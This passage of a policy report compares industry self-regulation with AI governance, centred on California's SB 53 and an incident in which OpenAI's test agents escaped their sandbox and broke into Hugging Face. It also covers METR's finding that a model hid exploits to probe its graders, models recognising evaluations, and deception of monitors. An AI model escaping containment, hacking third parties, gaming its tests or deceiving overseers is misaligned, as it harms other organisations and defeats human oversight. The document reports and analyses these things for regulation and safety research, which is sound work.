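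Levine (2012) gave more detail in testimony to Congress under the same title. The improvement lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or credit ratings, and 4.4% of the inspected firms closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. They counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that firms must keep, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make a successful inspection seem to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal regulator imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few of them for poor record-keeping.

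The study was not quite the randomised controlled trial that Levine calls it. The researchers did not know the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they built a comparison group by matching each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region. For this reason the US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the study, rated the evidence for cause and effect as "moderate". It was still confident that the inspections explained at least part of the improvement, because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

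The study does not show why inspections worked. Firms may have repaired faults to avoid fines, learned from the inspector, or paid more attention to safety afterwards. It also covers only single-site firms in California with at least ten employees. Still, it suggests that the state's safety rules were relevant to injuries, because making firms follow irrelevant rules would have been unlikely to prevent any.

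The testimony also explains why a good safety record among the members of a voluntary scheme can mislead. The federal regulator runs Voluntary Protection Programs for workplaces with strong safety systems, and it reports that participants have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries. But firms need a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. Levine imagines that 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and that the methods have no effect. After two years, some firms would have fewer injuries by luck, and only those would qualify. The members would then seem to have gone from average to excellent by following the programme. To judge the programme fairly, a researcher would also have to count the firms that tried the methods and failed to qualify.

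### Plans without targets

A rule can also reduce harm without setting a standard of performance. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied laws on toxic chemicals in 14 American states. The laws required factories to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The study compared factories under these laws with factories elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Toxic releases fell further at the factories that had to plan, by about 30%, although the difference faded after about six years.

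*Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, by Ramirez Harrington, found a similar pattern in factories owned by large listed companies between 1991 and 2001. Factories in states with mandatory planning adopted more measures to prevent pollution. Mandatory planning probably helps because managers who have to look for waste find some that is cheap to remove. That would also explain why the benefit faded, since a factory can only make its easiest savings once.

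These results count against the view that Responsible Care failed because it left the goals to the companies. Coglianese and Nash (2006) put the programme in the same broad category as laws that require companies to plan, because both try to change how a firm manages itself. Those laws also let companies set their own goals, yet they seem to have reduced pollution. But they covered every factory of the relevant kind, including those whose owners would never have volunteered, and compliance was legally required. Those differences may explain the better result, though no study has isolated their effects.

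This suggests that a law like SB 53, which also requires plans without setting a minimum level of safety, can lead to real improvements early on. It gives less reason to expect the improvements to continue once developers have taken the cheap precautions.

### Documentation inside AI companies

Technology companies have had several years to build their own procedures for responsible AI, a broad term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of the people who do this work. Five of the paper's nine authors work at Microsoft.

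The review found a large increase in documentation. Before about 2022, teams often kept no record of why they chose a dataset or how they evaluated a model. More recent studies describe staff whose job includes recording these decisions, and at some companies good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Some of this documentation is clearly useful. For example, several companies keep databases of failures reported by users, which help engineers understand how a system behaves outside the laboratory.

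But staff in many of the studies feared that the work was turning into box-ticking. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave it lower priority than building and releasing products. Some employees had time for only a superficial bias check. In one study, developers ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

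Deng and colleagues compare this with Edelman's employers and suggest that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in AI. They are right to be cautious, because 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews can show that employees think a document changed nothing, but not how much harm it prevented. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers, where the pace and stakes may create different pressures.

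The review also offers evidence for regulation. Companies often created policies, hired specialists and set aside money because they expected new laws, sometimes before any were in force. Employees used the prospect of enforcement to persuade managers to fund their work. To keep that investment from producing only paperwork, Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies to justify the trade-offs they make and to show how they acted on the risks they found.

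### What separated the successes from the failures

The main cases differ in who checked, what a company risked and how closely the check matched real conditions.

| Case | Who checked | What a company risked | What the check covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | Expulsion, in theory | Management practices | No faster cuts in pollution, but probably fewer accidents |
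| Car emissions rules before 2017 | Official test bodies | Large fines | A short laboratory test | Over half of the official improvement did not reach the road |
| Random inspections in California | State inspectors | Fines | Working sites | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| State pollution-planning laws | State authorities | Legal penalties | Whether the factory had a plan | Larger cuts in releases, which faded |

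Outside inspection and penalties both seem to help. King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to assess one another's plants. The institute twice passed its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work they cite, credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King later summarised the research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, saying that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and judge compliance clearly and impartially.

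Neither condition is enough by itself. The carmakers faced outside tests and heavy fines, which gave them a strong reason to do well in a test that didn't resemble ordinary driving closely enough. The heavier the fine, the more a company gains by exploiting a weak test, so raising penalties without improving the test can make the results less reliable. Responsible Care's certifiers were independent, but introducing them had no measurable effect on accidents. California's inspectors had legal powers and also visited working sites, where they could see the machines that injured people.

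These cases are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to prove which condition matters most. The planning laws are a partial exception to the pattern, since they reduced pollution without checks on anyone's results. The safest inference is that outside checks and penalties work best when what inspectors examine is close to what causes harm.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

AI developers face much the same incentives as companies in these industries, because the incentives don't depend on the technology. Like a carmaker, an AI developer can improve its score on a safety test by making its product safer or by preparing it for the test, and it will be tempted to choose whichever is cheaper. A developer that grades itself can also be lenient, as chemical companies in the Responsible Care program could.

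AI changes faster than cars do, which makes the testing problem worse. Europe took eight years after setting binding targets to introduce a better test, but cars changed slowly enough for the old one to remain somewhat useful. An AI test can become too easy within a year. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make cars do this, but a model might learn it in training without anyone at the company intending it, so a regulator could get a misleading result even from an honest developer.

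Rare disasters are harder to learn from than common injuries. The California study could detect a 9.4% fall in injuries because people in dangerous industries get hurt every year. Suppose that each of ten AI developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that inspections halve it. If the risks are independent, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 37% without inspections (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 61% with them (0.995¹⁰⁰). A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the inspections had worked, so an evaluator would also have to look at near misses and other early signs. For frequent harms, such as leaks of personal data, a study like California's would be feasible if a regulator chose some of its inspections at random.

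AI inspectors would also know less than California's workplace inspectors. A workplace inspector who finds an unguarded saw knows what injury it could cause and how to prevent it. Nobody knows as much about which flaws in a frontier model lead to disaster.

The nuclear industry may be the closest parallel, because it also consists of a few companies worried about rare disasters. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each operator had a reason to care about the others' safety. Frontier developers share that interest to some extent. But King and Lenox note that regulation limited economic competition between nuclear operators, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs did not risk losing its market to a rival. An AI developer that delays a model does run that risk, and it would have more reason than a nuclear operator to hide a fault from inspectors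 or dispute their findings.

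## What did California's AI safety law catch in 2026?

California's SB 53 had been in force for about six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into another company's systems. According to news coverage, the law did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. That is probably right, but the law is broader in places than the coverage suggests. It also imposes other duties that OpenAI may or may not have met.

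### Who owes what under SB 53

The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, or has started training one meant to exceed that threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also has more than $500 million in revenue. In AGORA's copy of the statute, most of the heavier duties apply to large developers.

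A large developer must follow its published framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

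Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can be little more than an information sheet with the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Deploying a model means making it available to someone outside the company. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a model still in testing needs no report.

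Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law also protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need only have reasonable cause for their belief, even if nobody has been harmed. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that employees who suffer retaliation can sue under the law,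 which otherwise only the Attorney General can do.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large", and 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion. Many violations could add up to a larger total, but the statute has no rule for counting them. A developer that omitted a promised safeguard for 30 days might have committed one violation or thirty. The penalty clause also mentions only large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, even though the law requires the report.

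### The July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. Agents running on the models left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, the agents were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and described it publicly on 16 July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI connected the attack to its test only days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and announced the connection on 21 July.

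Politico reported that the event fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report it because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

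| What the statute requires | The July break-in, on the published facts |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | The right kind of conduct, but no reported harm on the required scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
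| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguable |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The July agents appear to have done both, but the published accounts describe no deaths and no damage close to $1 billion.

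These thresholds can produce odd results. If an escaped agent destroys a company's records and causes $900 million in damage, but deceives and injures nobody, its developer does not have to report this as a critical safety incident. If another escaped agent interferes with a hospital's equipment and injures one patient, its developer must file a report within 15 days.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's models did, it would probably have broken a federal computer fraud law. A human hacker can commit a crime without causing a billion dollars of damage, but under SB 53 a developer generally doesn't have to report its model's attack unless the result is much worse than that crime requires.

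### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

The clause on deception is the only one that doesn't require death, injury or damage. It is also the hardest to apply to the July incident, because a model can escape without deceiving anyone, and the published accounts mostly describe that kind of escape. The state's later lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), but this allegation is about OpenAI's models in general. To apply the clause to July, an investigator would have to find that these agents hid their escape from OpenAI's own monitoring.

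The exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests. It appears only in the deception clause, so a developer would still have to report a loss of control that injured someone during a test. Even there, it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that any hacking test involves getting a model to bypass controls, but it had asked the models to attack the test's targets, not OpenAI's own defences.

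The agents' conduct would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI would find this hard to deny completely. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls if safeguards are inadequate.

So Politico's account of the reporting duty is probably right, unless the agents deceived OpenAI. OpenAI's staff are best placed to know whether they did, and a developer is the first to decide whether its own incident must be reported. Outsiders can't easily check that decision, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, but the public can't tell whether this included a report under SB 53.

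### The duties that still applied

Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in, it could have breached SB 53 in how it ran the test. For example, if OpenAI promised a safeguard for dangerous internal tests in its framework but left it out, it broke the law. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty even though the escape injured nobody.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges in its introduction that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. The introduction does not identify those policies. If they are not part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding, breaking them does not by itself breach the framework duty. There is also a dispute about whether the models had crossed a danger threshold in OpenAI's framework.

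SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. If a court agreed, it might find that OpenAI had violated this ban as well as the laws named in the suit, depending on exactly what OpenAI had claimed.

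The gap in the reporting duty is therefore not evidence that OpenAI either complied with or broke the rest of the law. Whatever an investigator eventually finds about OpenAI's framework, the July incident shows that an AI system can seriously intrude on another company without clearly triggering the duty to report.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law.

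A year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* argued for aligning California's rules with federal standards and warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation". CEQA is a California environmental law that, according to the letter, made it much harder to build housing.

The proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not cover every kind of escape. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure, and such an attack need not affect a third party. A model that sent the police a false tip might not breach anyone's security. The request, as reported, was for monitoring. If legislators added only that duty, a developer would have to look for break-ins but would not have to report one that injured nobody. To require reports of those break-ins, legislators would also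 have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a less flattering interpretation. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which makes systems for controlling AI, said that OpenAI may already be able to afford such safeguards, while newer competitors would have to spend heavily on staff and monitoring. The rules could then protect OpenAI's lead. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it warned that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

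Kimura's argument is weaker if the new duties apply only to large frontier developers, because a start-up with little revenue would be exempt, though it is stronger for a competitor just above the $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI had meanwhile started monitoring its newer model Astra during training, so a monitoring rule might require little more of it but much more of its competitors. This does not make the rule a bad one, and Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be necessary and also help OpenAI.

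### The Attorney General sues under older laws

In August, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

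His first claim relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. His second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or many people. The state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than good to society, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains.

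The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that the figure counts losses of control that the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

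OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He said the company would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's office.

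The complaint's title and introduction do not mention SB 53. The title cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, and news reports list the same two claims. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because a claim about "unlawful" business practices can rest on the breach of another statute. Its omission does not mean the state has concluded that OpenAI complied with it. SB 53 also preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so OpenAI could prove that it had complied fully with SB 53 and still lose.

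The older laws also offer remedies that the penalty clause of SB 53 does not. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, return money or property acquired through unfair competition, and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. They would be much larger if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who received a misleading statement. In either case, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more for public safety than the penalties.

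Broad laws give developers less guidance, however. A developer can determine fairly precisely from SB 53's definitions when it must file a report, but it can't look up how much dangerous testing amounts to a public nuisance. If the case produces a detailed ruling, other developers will have a better idea of the limits, but only after the event that prompted the case.

Four days before the state sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and no realistic plan to prevent continued harm. The Russian trade outlet Sostav, in *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI*, relays a report that the nonprofits want the companies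 to suspend further AI development. Such an order would go far beyond SB 53, which lets a developer continue after an incident if it has met its duties.

Both complaints are allegations. Soon after the state filed its case, IBTimes UK reported that no court had ruled on it, and The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published on 23 November, mentions no ruling.

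### Judging a disclosure law by what it reveals

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, so it can reasonably be judged by what the state and the public learned because of it. The public learned about the July attack because Hugging Face described the intrusion and OpenAI then voluntarily disclosed its part in it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and Constantin reports that none of these events triggered the law. The Attorney General's office was already investigating OpenAI when it obtained from the company the figure of more than 80 losses of control.

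KQED compares the law with California's rules on data breaches, which require a company to reveal that someone has hacked it. No similar rule required the developer of the AI that did the hacking to tell the public. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, or OpenAI had not traced it, people outside the two companies might not have known that an AI system was responsible. A developer that doesn't disclose its AI systems' escapes may look safer than one that does.

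Officials may have learned more from the law than the public did. Before July, OpenAI may have sent the Office of Emergency Services useful assessments of the risks from internal use, but such assessments are confidential. The public also benefited because SB 53 made published frameworks enforceable, which gave a watchdog grounds to allege a breach in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in February. The July attack doesn't show that SB 53 had no effect on safety, because OpenAI's testing might have been even less secure without the law.

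A narrow reporting duty also has advantages. Developers learn about dangerous behaviour by deliberately provoking it. If they had to report every instance, officials could receive hundreds of harmless laboratory results, and some companies might test less. But legislators could exempt behaviour that stays inside the laboratory and still require a report when a model enters someone else's computer without permission. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident comes close to this rule.

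State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought it was a strong, meaningful bill that Governor Gavin Newsom would sign, and that his work was not finished. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill partly because its focus on the largest models might give people "a false sense of security". A short list of reportable incidents could have the same effect.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. If none of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control met the law's definition of a critical safety incident, the first report could omit them all and still be accurate.

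## How does regulating capabilities compare with regulating compliance?

Under SB 53, whether a developer must report an incident depends mainly on how much harm the incident did. The July break-in showed that OpenAI's agents could hack into another company without human help, but that ability did not clearly trigger the duty to report. Some proposals would tie duties to the ability itself. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation, with obligations proportional to capabilities and risks.

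"Capability" here usually means what the AI system can do, but a regulator can also judge the developer's capability to control risk. Set beside compliance-focused regulation, the rules take roughly these forms:

- Compliance-focused: every developer must take precaution *A*.
- Based on the system's capability: if a model can do *C*, its developer must take precaution *A*.
- Based on the developer's capability: the developer must show that it can keep the risk acceptably low.

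A developer can obey or break a rule of any of these forms, and any of them can be weak. Suppose a law required special safeguards only for models that could black out a whole country unaided. Every developer might comply, yet a model that could black out one city would need no special safeguards. The law would also be weak if it set a sensible threshold but only required developers to hold a meeting when a model crossed it. Regulating capabilities changes what the rule refers to, from a procedure to a model or an organisation, but someone still has to check that developers comply.

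### From threshold to safeguard

A capability rule starts with a threshold. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity, for example, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

Next, someone tests the model. The testers have to give it good tools, enough time and skilled instructions, because a criminal might do the same. They also need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The developer or a regulator then compares the results with the threshold and classifies the model. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer must apply stronger safeguards or stop.

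METR's published template for developers whose models have not reached the frontier adds an early warning stage before the full evaluation. A test just before release may come too late. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) criticised a common type of policy proposal for treating AI like a car with a faulty brake line, which threatens the public only once it is on the road. An AI system could escape and do damage while its developer is still building it, as OpenAI's agents did three years after the paper.

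The main attraction of a capability rule is that it applies to the models that could do the most damage. A start-up whose chatbot suggests recipes would have no obligations under a rule triggered by hacking ability. The rule also stays relevant when training methods change, because it doesn't depend on how a model acquired the ability.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Legislators often avoid measuring ability directly and count the computing operations that a developer used in training. The usual rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (a number that training adjusts) and each token (a piece of text that the model reads). A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about

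6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

That is nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just below California's 10^26.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why this number appealed to governments. Models had improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing power to train them, so a regulator could roughly foresee what a large training run would produce. Large runs also need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which officials can track, and only a few rich companies can afford them. A developer can also estimate the number before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

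The EU formally treats compute only as evidence of capability. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model belongs in the strictest class if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or the Commission decides that it does. Passing 10^25 operations creates a presumption that the model belongs there. Caputo expected this threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a small regulator a clear place to start.

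The number is becoming a worse guide because developers and users can now add a lot of ability after training. They can let a model reason longer before it answers, try a problem many times, or use tools and a memory. Suppose a model breaks into a computer on only 5% of attempts but can tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of getting in (1 − 0.95^50), with no further training.

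*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model does more computation during use. The smaller model would fall below both the European and the Californian threshold. Developers can also stay under a threshold by reusing parts of existing models or fine-tuning a smaller one. California's law counts later fine-tuning, which closes part of this gap, but not computation during use.

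Caputo wrote when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs, and warned that larger runs might stop producing better models. The case against relying on compute doesn't depend on that forecast, because smaller models could become dangerous by other means even if larger runs kept producing better models. Ansari concludes that a compute threshold remains a useful first screen but isn't enough on its own.

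OpenAI has proposed another measure. On 1 December 2026, its leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants to base these levels on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

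perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity changes smoothly and can be measured throughout training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Training compute has much the same limitation. OpenAI published its own models' figures, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

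### Can anyone measure the ability itself?

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how uncertain a direct test can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. It does this by fitting a curve to the model's results on software tasks of different lengths. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the horizon, the chance of success is roughly

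*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) counted these cheating attempts.

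| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you are in boots. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

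Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but not under either of the others. None of the methods is obviously right for a regulator. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which the test didn't establish, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. If the regulator is worried about hacking, breaking into the marking system is itself evidence of the dangerous ability.

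METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and was not Critical in that category. This conclusion was reasonable, but it was a judgement based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports that they did not make it change any conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

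Another difficulty is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Korzekwa describes a similar problem in a much simpler system. The researcher Charles Ofria simulated evolving organisms and tried to remove any mutation that made them reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stop reproducing in it, so they passed the test and then multiplied as before.

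In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The training cut the rate at which one model, o3, acted covertly in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers showed that this belief made covert behaviour less likely. Awareness of testing rose during ordinary training too. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests, but the researchers couldn't determine how much.

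Newer results have not removed the doubt. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and sometimes reasoned about the evaluation. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse conduct. But it added that if later models misbehaved much less, they might just have learned to avoid detection.

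OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits better training, but Astra would also have scored zero if it had behaved well only because it recognised the trap. The score alone can't show which explanation is right.

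Some evidence suggests that such tests still work. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that OpenAI cancelled the release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed more deception and more acting beyond its instructions. But other failures have emerged only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures.

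Capability tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended browser, the testers know that it can. If it fails, they may have given it too little time or poor tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. A capability law therefore has to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. If the law then treats the model as lacking the ability, the developer gains from running weak tests. If it assumes the model has the ability, some harmless models will need expensive safeguards, but the developer has a reason to test well.

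### Who declares the line crossed?

The dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" level shows what can happen when the developer makes that decision alone. The July break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Nolan quotes several experts who thought OpenAI's threshold had already been passed. Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

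Critics conceded at the time that the flaws might not have been severe enough, but that doubt concerns only the condition about finding flaws of all severity levels. A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out a new attack from a general goal, and the critics' case is stronger on that condition. The agents chose their own target without being told to attack it, and worked out a way in over several days. OpenAI could still reply that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target or that the strategy was not "novel", since its framework leaves both words open to argument.

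OpenAI gave a partial answer on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, the lower level, but could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the break-in, was Critical. The post did not specifically address the unreleased model that was involved in the break-in.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, based on strong evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. The answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also escaped a browser's protective sandbox and took full control of a well-defended operating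 system.

A Critical rating is supposed to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements, and declared Astra Critical four days later. Because the rating came after the new requirements, OpenAI could argue that it already had the safeguards needed to end a halt.

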